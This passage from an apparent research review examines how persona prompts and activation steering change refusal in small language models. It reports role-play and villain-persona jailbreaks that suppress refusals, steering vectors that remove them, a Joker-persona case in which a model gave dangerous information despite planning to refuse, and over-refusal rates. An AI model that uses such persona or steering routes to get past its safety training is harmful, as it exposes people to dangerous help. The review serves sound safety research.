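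Villains raised the scores most, but heroes such as Gandalf and Hermione Granger also raised them somewhat. The increase for heroes is better evidence for a general effect of playing a character than anything in Li and colleagues' results for Llama. Gandalf is neither careless nor callous, so the model presumably wasn't complying because he would have. However, the test used only 30 requests. It also used one wording around the character's name and had no comparison with neutral text of the same length, so some of the effect could come from that wording.

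Llama-3.1-8B was one of the five other models, and none of its scores exceeded 0.10, even when it played a villain. That seems to conflict with the 41.4% it reached with a careless personality. But the character test put the persona in the user's message instead of the system prompt, used different requests, and scored how harmful the answer was instead of labelling it safe or unsafe. A hesitant list of plagiarism tips could be labelled unsafe but get a low harm score. Llama's safety training may also have covered villains better than careless people, since villains are a more obvious way to attack a model.

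### Declining harmless requests

*No for Some, Yes for Others* looked for false refusals in 16 models, 12 of them small. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, whether a text was polite, and whether it was offensive. The prompts asked how a certain kind of person, such as a Muslim person or a transgender man, would answer. The 15 kinds were defined by gender, race, religion or disability.

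Nine templates and 15 personas gave 135 possible prompts for each sentence pair. The researchers drew ten of these at random for each of the 3,000 pairs, which reduced the total from 405,000 prompts per model to 30,000, or about 2,000 per persona. Because the draws were random, a persona was unlikely to get unusually difficult pairs or an unusual mix of templates.

False refusals averaged 1.4% for the sentence pairs, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. The models differed enormously, as these rates for five small models show (in percent):

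| Model | Sentence pairs | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.87 | 30.08 | 76.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 1.59 | 23.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 6.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.05 | 7.71 | 13.18 |

The median refusal rate on the offensiveness task was about 2% among the 12 small models, so the average mostly reflects a few models, above all the two from the Llama 2 family. In the models that did refuse, mentioning a persona often clearly changed the refusal rate. It raised Llama-3-8B's rate on this task from 9.4% to 23.5%. Gemma-2-9B almost never refused without a persona.

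Refusal depended largely on whether the prompt allowed a free answer, as a third of them did, or demanded only a label. On the offensiveness task, Gemma-2-9B refused 39.7% of the free-answer prompts and 13.2% of all prompts, so nearly all its refusals came from the free-answer prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 54.6% of the free-answer prompts and, calculating from its overall rate, about 8% of the label-only ones.

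The researchers used an index to compare the influence of the model, the task, the persona and the template. For refusals, which either happen or don't, it simplifies to:

index = average of |refusal rate for one persona − overall rate| / (2 × overall rate × (1 − overall rate))

The same formula works for the other factors, with one model or one task in place of one persona. The index is 0 if a factor makes no difference to the refusal rate and 1 if it completely determines whether the model refuses. The model had the highest index, followed by the task, the persona and the template. Applying the formula to the published refusal rates gives about 0.7 for the model, 0.3 for the task and just under 0.2 for the persona. These values needn't add up to 1 because they aren't shares of a total.

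The template may matter more than its last place suggests. In a regression on the same data, each of the six templates that demanded a label reduced the odds of refusal by a factor of 4 to 7 compared with one of the free-answer templates. Among the personas, only Black and White people changed the odds by more than a factor of 4 compared with an atheist, raising them about 14-fold and 9-fold respectively.

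Averaged over models and tasks, refusal rates were 14.7% for Black people, 12.3% for White people, 4.3% for men and 4.2% for able-bodied people. The researchers attribute the differences to bias in safety training, which may be right. But the prompts included questions such as whether a Black person would call a text offensive, and a model could reasonably decline to generalise about what Black people think. This would explain why White people had the second-highest rate, and why the sentence pairs, where race is irrelevant, caused so few refusals. The study would then provide little evidence about a model told to *be* a Black person.

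### Roles that lead to refusal

A prompt can also give the model the job of refusing. Hu and colleagues wrote a safety monitor role that raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of attacks on safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. (The model was apparently Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in their example.) The shortest version of the role raised the rate by 8.9 points and the longest by 17.7, so the detailed instructions accounted for about half of the larger gain.

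In their example, the user's message contained an attempt to give the model an unrestricted persona. The model accepted that persona and threatened the user when the system prompt had no safety persona, but declined to play it when the system prompt included one. The threatening reply was unpleasant but contained no practical help, so counting refusals would overstate the importance of the change.

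Refusing more harmful requests is useful only if the model still answers harmless ones. An informal experiment measured refusals of both kinds of request in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It tested the model without a system prompt and with a short description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a list of principles, a list of rules, and combinations of the three. Every prompt greatly increased refusals of harmful requests. With the best of them, the model's refusals of harmful requests came within 5% of those of a similar model with extra safety training, and it refused only about half as many of the harder harmless requests and a fifth to a tenth as many of the easier ones.

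The short description caused the most false refusals of the three, possibly because it instructed the model to avoid harm but gave little detail about what counted as harmful. The results varied a lot between the three runs, and the safety-trained model had a different base model, so small differences between the prompts mean little.

That experiment seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that their two R1-trained models never refused, even as safety monitors. They argue that a persona can only amplify behaviour that survived training. The other distillation started from a different base model, which may have kept more of its refusals. Hu and colleagues' 256-token limit could also have hidden refusals that came after long reasoning.

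Models sometimes decline a question because the character they are playing wouldn't know the answer. Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash expert roles that didn't match the question, such as an economist facing a physics problem. On average, it declined in 10.56 of 25 attempts per question (42%), typically saying that it lacked the expertise. These are false refusals by the usual definition, but they are realistic behavior for an economist asked about quantum mechanics. Llama-3.1-8B did something similar when playing the kindergartener who had only learned to count to 10. A strong persona could therefore increase refusals of difficult harmless questions while reducing refusals of harmful ones.

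### Does lost reasoning explain lost refusals?

The careless persona raised Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe-response rate to 41.4%, but probably not by suppressing deliberation, since the model writes no thinking trace to remove. A persona can evidently weaken refusals without shortening written reasoning.

A persona might still work partly through the reasoning in a model that does write a trace. To find out, an experimenter would give a model such as Qwen3-8B the same harmful requests with and without a persona, and with thinking switched on and off. The table gives hypothetical numbers of refusals per 100 requests under three explanations:

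| Explanation | Thinking off, no persona | Thinking off, persona | Thinking on, no persona | Thinking on, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The persona only reduces reasoning | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| The persona replaces the character that refuses | 80 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Reasoning overrules the persona | 80 | 60 | 90 | 88 |

In the top row, the persona has no effect when the model doesn't reason. In the middle row, it lowers refusals by 20 with or without reasoning. In the bottom row, it lowers them by 20 without reasoning but only 2 with it, so making the model reason first would be a good defence even though the persona didn't lower refusals by reducing reasoning. All three rows are based on the assumption that reasoning increases refusal. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes decreases refusal in Qwen3-8B, in which case a persona that reduced reasoning could increase refusals.

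To show whether the persona changed what the trace contained, an experimenter would have to swap traces between conditions as well as switch thinking on and off. Suppose the model refuses 90 requests under a neutral prompt and 60 as a pirate. If it refuses 85 when the pirate prompt is paired with traces from the neutral condition, the swap has restored 25 of the 30 lost refusals, so most of the persona's effect came through the trace. Even this result would be ambiguous, because a trace in the default assistant's voice might restore the assistant's character as well as its reasoning.

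### Reasoning towards compliance

The nearest evidence comes from larger models. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which both write thinking traces, on 160 harmful requests with ten of the personas. Across all runs, with and without the harmless example exchanges, the unsafe-response rates were 17.9% for the DeepSeek model and 15.2% for QwQ. With the system prompt alone, they were 21.5% and 23.3%.

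Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces the risk from personas without eliminating it. But they never switched the reasoning off, and their results for other models offer little support for this conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B's rates over the same ten personas average 21.9% with the system prompt alone, so a model with a quarter of the parameters and no thinking trace did about as well. The comparison is rough because the reasoning models answered fewer requests and belong to other families.

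The traces themselves are more informative. The researchers searched them for phrases in six categories, including recognising harm, justifying compliance, recalling a policy and correcting an earlier inclination to comply. For the DeepSeek model, they report how the average number of matching sentences changed from the neutral persona:

| Persona | Justifying compliance | Recognising harm |
|---|---|---|
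| Low conscientiousness | +0.94 | +0.03 |
| Dark Triad (callous and manipulative) | +0.80 | −0.12 |
| Anxious and impulsive | +0.79 | −0.05 |
| High neuroticism | +0.15 | −0.31 |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | −0.38 | +0.11 |
| High agreeableness | −0.43 | +0.08 |

Under the careless persona, the model recognised harm about as often as under the neutral one but wrote almost one more sentence per trace in favour of complying. If the counts are accurate, it deliberated no less but reached a different conclusion, as a careless person might. It recognised harm less often under the highly neurotic persona, so suppression may play some part with certain personas. However, the counts rely on phrase matching that nobody checked against human readings, and a sentence that raises a justification only to reject it could count as a match.

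Li and colleagues also suggest that recalling policies and self-correcting matter more for safety than the length of the reasoning. QwQ's traces were substantially shorter than the DeepSeek model's but contained more of both behaviors, and QwQ had a lower overall rate of unsafe responses. With only two models, many other differences could explain the gap. QwQ was also slightly less safe with the system prompt alone. Its lower overall rate came from the runs with example exchanges, and its advantage was clearer under activation steering.

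The differences between domains don't support the suggestion much either. Cybersecurity requests produced the longest traces in the two reasoning models, at 540 words on average, and the most frequent self-correction, in 56% of traces. Cybersecurity also had the highest average unsafe-response rate of any domain among the models without thinking traces. Harder or more ambiguous requests may cause both more self-correction and more mistakes.

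### Reflection and false refusal

Reflection can also make a small model refuse less, for good reasons. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, tested five chat models without personas on XSTest. This test contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), alongside requests that really are harmful. One prompt asked the model to answer directly and another asked it to reflect on the request first. The figures are the percentage of requests with which the model complied:

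| Model | Harmless, direct | Harmless, reflecting | Harmful, direct | Harmful, reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | 48 | 54 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma-1-7B | 52 | 68 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 84 | 94 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86 | 94 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 93 | 2 | 1 |

Reflection reduced false refusals by 6 to 16 points in all five models. It hardly changed how they handled harmful requests, but there was little room for improvement because the models already declined at least 98% of them. A model under a careless persona has more room, so reflection might help it more, though Si and colleagues didn't test that.

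Si and colleagues also trained 15 models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, nine of them small, to reflect before refusing. The training data contained 1,800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. In one version of the data, a short reflection and a standard refusal followed each harmful request. The other version had only the refusal. Although every reflection ended in a refusal, the models trained on them made fewer false refusals. Si and colleagues attribute this to the models relying less on alarming words such as "kill". Reflections written by GPT-4 worked better than those the models wrote themselves.

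Safety changed little in Gemma-2-9B, the small model with detailed results. It complied with 7% of one set of malicious instructions after training without reflections, 10% after training on its own reflections, and 3% after training on GPT-4's.

These results make it harder to attribute lost refusals to lost reasoning. If a persona stopped a small model from reflecting, the model should fall back on judging requests by alarming words and refuse more harmless ones. The persona would then weaken refusals of harmful requests only if it also had some other effect. Measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same experiment would help to separate these effects.

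No published study seems to have varied both persona and reasoning in a small model, so it remains unknown how much of the drop in refusals in these models comes from changes in the reasoning trace. In one example from a model of unknown size, a user asked Mistral's chat service for dangerous information while it was playing the Joker. In its reasoning trace, the model identified the danger and planned to refuse firmly while keeping the character's dark humour, but its reply kept the humour and gave the information.

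## How a persona acts on refusal inside the model

If the Joker example is typical, a persona interferes somewhere between recognising harm and refusing. Most small chat models write no reasoning trace, so researchers look for the interference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word.

### Directions in activation space

Llama-3.1-8B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which its 32 layers update in turn. To find a direction for some property, researchers run the model on prompts with and without that property, then subtract the average activations:

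*v* = mean activation with the property − mean activation without it

For the refusal direction, the two sets are harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can then add a direction to the activation *h* at some layer, with a number *α* setting the strength:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

They can also project the direction out, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v̂*)*v̂*

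Here *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1, and *h* · *v̂* measures how far the activation extends in that direction. In two dimensions, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v̂* is (1, 0), adding 2*v̂* gives (5, 4) and projecting out *v̂* gives (0, 4).

Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of −0.18 is small but unlikely to be chance. It can also matter in practice, because adding 10 units of a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 moves the activation 1.8 units away from refusal.

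### Steering towards compliance

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li built a direction for a "compliant" persona by subtracting the average activations under eight instructions to be evasive from those under eight instructions to answer fully. They added this direction at layer 20 while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B responded to 313 harmful requests under an ordinary assistant prompt. In some runs they also added the refusal direction, or projected out the persona direction or a random one.

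The table gives the percentage of responses with each of their three labels. Every row after the first includes the persona steering.

| Intervention | Llama: refusal | Llama: bypass | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: bypass | Qwen: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
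| Refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 66.1 | 10.9 |
| Refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 69.6 | 16.9 | 13.4 |
| Refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 | 70.0 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Persona projected out at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Persona projected out at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
| Persona projected out at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
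| Persona projected out at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| Random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

Persona steering nearly eliminated Llama's refusals and more than halved Qwen's. But fewer than half of Llama's responses counted as bypass, meaning they didn't refuse and a classifier judged them harmful.

The label "degenerate" covered every response that fit no other category. A quarter of Qwen's responses received it even without steering. An ordinary chat model is unlikely to write nonsense that often, so some of these responses were probably harmless answers, or refusals whose wording wasn't on the list of phrases. The 56.2% in steered Llama may therefore also include coherent text. Both steered models coherently answered all 50 harmless questions that Zhong and Li asked, so the steering hadn't made them incoherent in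 general.

### Is refusal computed but not expressed?

Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes refusal in its earlier layers, but the persona stops it from expressing refusal in the later ones. They conclude this because projecting out the persona direction at layer 20 or 22 restores refusal, while projecting out a random direction doesn't. Adding the refusal direction also helps restore refusal at layer 22, but not at layer 14.

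Much of this follows from the experiment's design. The researchers added the vector at layer 20, so the earlier layers process the request exactly as they would without steering, and whatever they normally compute about refusal is still there. The experiment therefore could not have shown the vector acting before layer 20.

The result at layer 20 is the most impressive in the table and the least informative. Adding the vector and then projecting it out at the same layer gives:

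(*h* + *αv*) − ((*h* + *αv*) · *v̂*)*v̂* = *h* − (*h* · *v̂*)*v̂*

Projecting out the direction after adding the vector cancels the vector completely, whatever its strength. This leaves an unsteered model missing one component of its activations at one layer, which unsurprisingly refuses almost as often as usual. Projecting out the direction at layer 18 could not remove the vector, because the researchers added it two layers later.

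Layer 22 is a better test because by then the model has processed the added vector for two layers. Projecting the vector out at layer 22 still restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama, compared with 49.8% at layer 24. So the processing in layers 21 and 22 usually wasn't enough to prevent refusal, and most of the vector's effect came later. This is evidence about how a vector added at layer 20 works, but a persona prompt is present from the first layer and could affect the model much earlier.

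The random control rules out only the possibility that removing any direction at layer 22 restores refusal, because the random direction was nearly perpendicular to the persona direction and projecting it out removed less than 3% of the added vector. A more useful control would have *added* a random vector of the same length at layer 20. If that also reduced refusals, the effect might have little to do with personas.

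The results of adding the refusal direction at layer 14 are also hard to interpret, because the judges' ratings conflict. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of Llama's responses as unsafe, but their average score for harmful information from a GPT-4o judge was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The 95.8% of responses labelled bypass therefore probably contained very little real help. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the projection results.

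The direction has a more basic problem. One of the evasive instructions tells the model to "Always deflect, redirect, or refuse," and one of the compliant ones tells it not to replace answers with refusals. Subtracting the evasive set from the compliant set gives a direction away from being told to refuse. If adding it reduces refusal, that is little evidence of how a pirate or careless persona would behave.

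The researchers' answer is that the persona and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, so the two can't simply cancel. But they added a lot of the persona vector. They scaled it to a reference length and multiplied it by 3, so the push away from refusal was 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 reference lengths in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. Whether that is enough to matter depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests normally are at that layer. A direct test would remove the refusal component from the persona vector before adding it:

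*v* ← *v* − (*v* · *r̂*)*r̂*

where *r̂* is the refusal direction. If refusals still collapsed, direct cancellation couldn't be the explanation. It would also help to use a persona defined without mentioning refusal. Zhong and Li had already built directions for eight such traits, including hostile and nurturing, but used them only to test the tone of ordinary replies.

### When steering and prompting disagree

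*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reported that steering and prompting could have different effects. It studied user personas, meaning what the model believes about the person it is talking to. Llama 2 13B, slightly larger than the small models here, answered 39% of a set of disguised harmful requests. Of the well-meaning users described in the prompt, only a curious one significantly raised that rate. The researchers suspected that the model distrusted people who called themselves virtuous.

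Steering worked better. Pushing the activations away from the direction for a selfish user raised the rate to 52%, a relative increase of about a third, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it by only 7.7%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that they could often recover harmful content from earlier layers when the model refused, which is some independent support for the idea that refusal depends on later layers.

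Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for the model's own personality. They built each trait direction from 200 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair showing the high end of the trait and the other the low end. They scaled the directions to length 1 and added them at layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. For personas with several traits, they summed the directions.

On Llama, the conscientious and agreeable persona had an unsafe-response rate of 3.7% when prompted and 81.8% when steered, the highest of any steered persona. Asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the steered model called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began a numbered list. That answer hardly sounds like a conscientious person, although an eager, well-organised assistant with no scruples might write it. The careless persona gave tips when prompted but refused when steered.

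Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on cosines with the refusal direction. If a trait direction points away from refusal, steering towards the high end of the trait should make the model less safe than steering towards the low end. Their results for single traits on Llama allow a rough check:

| Trait | Mean cosine with refusal direction | Unsafe when steered high (%) | Unsafe when steered low (%) |
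|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2 | 29.5 |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0 | 40.7 |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7 | 62.5 |

The sign of the cosine correctly predicts which end of each trait is less safe, except for extraversion, where the cosine is close to zero. But both ends of every trait were less safe than the neutral persona, which had an unsafe-response rate of 3.8%. Steering towards low conscientiousness raised the rate to 29.5%, even though it moves the activations towards refusal. Some of the effect must therefore come from something other than movement towards or away from refusal, perhaps from disturbing the activations at all. Adding random vectors of the same length, as in the compliant-persona experiment, would show how much of the effect comes from that disturbance.

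Li and colleagues tested whether steering simply imposes a stronger personality than a prompt does. They had a judge rate the personality expressed in everyday replies, and found that the steering strength they had used was the closest match to prompting. In a test of five personas, weaker steering reduced the average unsafe-response rate to 11.3%, but the conscientious and agreeable persona never became safer than the careless one. These are good checks, but they match only the personality that a reader would notice. Inside the model, steering moved the activations three to five times as far from their usual position as prompting did.

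The effect also depends on the model. For the same conscientious and agreeable persona, the unsafe-response rates were:

| Model | Prompted (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.8 | 1.5 |

The two 27-billion-parameter models did not show this vulnerability. The small Qwen model showed it to a lesser extent, but averaged over all personas, it was safer when steered (9.4%) than when prompted (25.2%).

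Li and colleagues interpret the flat results for the larger models as robustness, but the steering may have been too weak. They used the same strength for every model and matched it to prompting only on Llama. Gemma's rate stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% under every steered persona, close to its 10.7% with a neutral prompt, which would also happen if the steering did almost nothing. A steering vector of length 1 could be large for one model and trivial for another because activations can differ greatly in scale. In the compliant-persona experiment, the raw persona vector at layer 20 was about seven times as long in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.1-8B.

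Steering experiments can show that certain internal changes would stop a model from refusing, but not that a persona prompt causes those changes. On Llama, the ranking of personas under steering poorly predicted their ranking under prompts. To test whether a prompt works through such a change, an experimenter would have to find one that the prompt causes, reverse it while leaving the prompt in place, and see whether refusal returns.

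### What a role-play prompt changes

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports an experiment close to this test. It compares how often Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B refused harmful requests given plainly and inside four role-play prompts. Average refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% on the plain requests to between 0% and 10.4% with role-play.

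The researchers also wrote a harmless counterpart for each request with the same topic and form. Subtracting average activations gives a harmful-minus-harmless contrast, much like a refusal direction. They measured how much of the plain contrast *r* survives in the contrast *δ* under role-play:

share retained = (*δ* · *r*) / ‖*r*‖²

A score of 1 means the contrast along the original direction is as strong as before, and 0 means none of it is left in that direction. The score was calculated separately for the tokens of the request and for the tokens that mark the start of the reply.

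In three of the models, when role-play turned a refusal into another kind of response, the later layers retained 75% to 80% of the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts at the request, but only 9% to 14% at the start of the reply. When the model still refused under role-play, the start of the reply retained 26% to 30%. The model apparently still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction has faded by the time it begins to answer.

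This is better evidence for "computed but not expressed" than the steering results, because the change comes from a prompt. But a strong contrast at the request doesn't prove that the model has classified the request as harmful. The harmful and harmless versions contain different words, and role-play doesn't change those words, so some contrast would remain there regardless. The Llama and Qwen comparisons are also confounded, because the plain requests came with a system message and the role-play versions didn't. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 retained at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

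Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing contrast back at the start of the reply, with the role-play prompt still in place. With the best settings, the models refused every request that the role-play had stopped them from refusing. The researchers had built and chosen these edits using the same requests, so the success rate is optimistic. On held-out requests, they tested other edits that reversed the average change caused by one part of the prompt. Those also increased refusal, but one of them raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so more refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a model has regained its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

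The persona raised harmful compliance less than the other parts of the prompt did. The researchers divided each prompt into the persona, the scenario, and the task and output instructions, and tested every combination. Averaged over the four models, adding the task instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the task instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4, but the other two parts had already raised compliance, which left less room for an increase. The personas also belonged to professional settings, and a villainous persona might have added more.

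Role-play prompts also differ from the compliant-persona vector in how they align with the refusal direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a role-play prompt's direction has a cosine with the refusal direction of +0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.74 in Mistral-7B. The compliant-persona vector had a cosine of −0.18 in the same Llama model. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it may partly represent signs that a request is suspicious. A role-play prompt written to extract harmful content could carry those signs and still get the model to comply.

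Persona prompts also begin to act much earlier than layer 20. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) tested Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions. The personas differed by one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". Activation patching copies part of the model's activations from one run into another. If the model answers correctly as a good student and wrongly as a bad one, copying the activations responsible for the difference from the first run into the second should restore the correct answer.

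In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, copying outputs worked best in the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 3, which process each token separately, and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11, which move information between tokens. Copying the first feed-forward layer's output only at the persona word worked nearly as well as copying it at every token. This is almost inevitable because the prompts differ only in that word, so replacing its earliest representation is nearly the same as changing the word. The attention result is more informative because it suggests which layers carry information about the persona to the rest of the prompt.

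The average probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.27 percentage points between positive and negative personas. Poonia and Jain did not measure refusal or written reasoning, but their method would suit both. For example, an experimenter could copy activations from a run with an assistant persona into a run with a pirate persona and see which ones bring back a refusal.

### The assistant axis

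If a persona weakens refusal by displacing the default assistant, moving the model back towards the assistant should make it safer. Lu and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles and recorded its average activations for each role that it adopted. They defined the assistant axis as:

assistant axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across fully adopted roles

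The main axis of variation among the roles had evaluators and consultants near the assistant's end and bards and ghosts near the other. In Qwen3-32B, the pirate role was one of the five least similar to the default assistant.

Prompts that assigned harmful personas produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering towards the assistant persona significantly reduced harmful responses. The model usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some models, so the assistant persona's influence on safety is broader than refusal.

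Constant steering also changes replies that were fine to begin with. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the activation falls below a threshold *τ* along the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose *v* has length 1 and the threshold is 5. If the activation extends 7 units along the axis, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it extends only 3 units, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the activation up to 5 units.

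The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of values from assistant and role-play responses, which was roughly the assistant's average. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Because the persona prompt stayed in place, the reduction is fairly direct evidence that displacing the assistant contributes to the harm.

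Distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful responses. In Qwen3-32B, the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Across roles and questions, position on the axis correlated moderately with later harmful responses (0.39 to 0.52).

Lu and colleagues didn't test capping on small models. Zhong and Li computed the axis in two of them and found it almost perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B). Capping a small model that is playing a pirate might therefore make its answers safer without bringing back many refusals.

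## Whether personas make answers formulaic

Suppose that a small model playing a pirate answers questions about taxes, volcanoes and chess with the same greeting, the same joke about rum and the same closing advice. Its answers are formulaic, even if the model sounds quite different when it plays a knight. Whether personas reduce variety therefore depends on which answers a researcher compares:

| Kind of variety | Persona | Question | Example |
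|---|---|---|---|
| Sample variety | Same | Same | The pirate answers one tax question 100 times |
| Question variety | Same | Different | The pirate answers 100 different questions |
| Persona variety | Different | Same | 100 characters answer one tax question |

A result about one kind of formulaic answer may not hold for the others. If each of 100 characters has its own catchphrase, asking them all the same tax question will produce 100 different openings, but asking one character 100 questions will produce the same opening every time. Answers can also vary across personas without the personas causing it. If the personas have no effect and the model picks one of ten answers at random, answers will vary as much between repeated samples from one character as between characters. Differences between personas are meaningful only if they exceed the differences between samples from the same persona.

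The complaint about formulaic answers mainly concerns question variety, because a user usually talks to one character about many things. Sample variety matters to someone who asks for another version of an answer, and persona variety matters to a researcher who simulates a population. A direct test would ask a small model the same questions with and without a strong persona, then compare how varied the two sets of answers are. Nobody seems to have published this test, and the most detailed evidence is about persona variety.

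### A thousand simulated people

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. Eight models played every persona. They rated 44 statements from a personality questionnaire, rated 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale, and wrote three self-introductions per persona. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

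The three small models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on characters from literature.

The 44 ratings make each persona, and each real person, a point in a 44-dimensional space. The researchers measured the resulting cloud of points in three ways. Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated persona nearby:

coverage = (1/*N*) × number of people *j* for whom *d*(*j*) ≤ *r*(*j*)

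Here *N* is the number of people, *d*(*j*) is the distance from person *j* to the nearest simulated persona, and *r*(*j*) is the distance from person *j* to the *k*-th nearest other person. The test is easier to pass for people with unusual answers, because their human neighbours are far away too.

Uniformity asks whether the personas spread out or sit in clumps. It uses the Hopkins statistic:

*H* = *R* / (*R* + *S*)

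*R* is the total distance from a set of random points in the space to each point's nearest persona, and *S* is the total distance from an equal number of personas to their nearest neighbours. When personas are clumped, they are close to one another but far from most random points, so *R* is larger than *S*. If *R* is nine times *S*, *H* is 0.9. Points scattered at random give an *H* of about 0.5, and a regular grid gives less.

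Complexity estimates how many independent ways the personas differ in. For a persona whose nearest neighbours lie at distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ:

complexity = −1 / (average of log(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ) for *i* = 1 to *k* − 1)

With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is about 1, as it would be for points along a line. With distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 4.7. In a space with many dimensions, most neighbours are almost the same distance away, so the estimate is high.

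The table also gives the effective number of answers (the inverse Simpson index), averaged over the questions. Consistency is explained below.

| Task and measure | People | Llama-3.1-8B | CoSER-Llama-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality: coverage | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Personality: *H* | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Personality: complexity | 14.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Personality: effective answers | 3.69 | 3.36 | 1.36 | 2.98 |
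| Moral dilemmas: complexity | | 41.8 | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Moral dilemmas: effective answers | | 2.99 | 4.27 | 1.20 |
| Introductions: complexity | | 16.6 | 21.4 | 17.5 |
| Introductions: most common opening | | 2.9% | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| Introductions: consistency | | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

On the personality questionnaire, all three small models produced populations that were more clumped and less complex than the real one. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 added little coverage or complexity.

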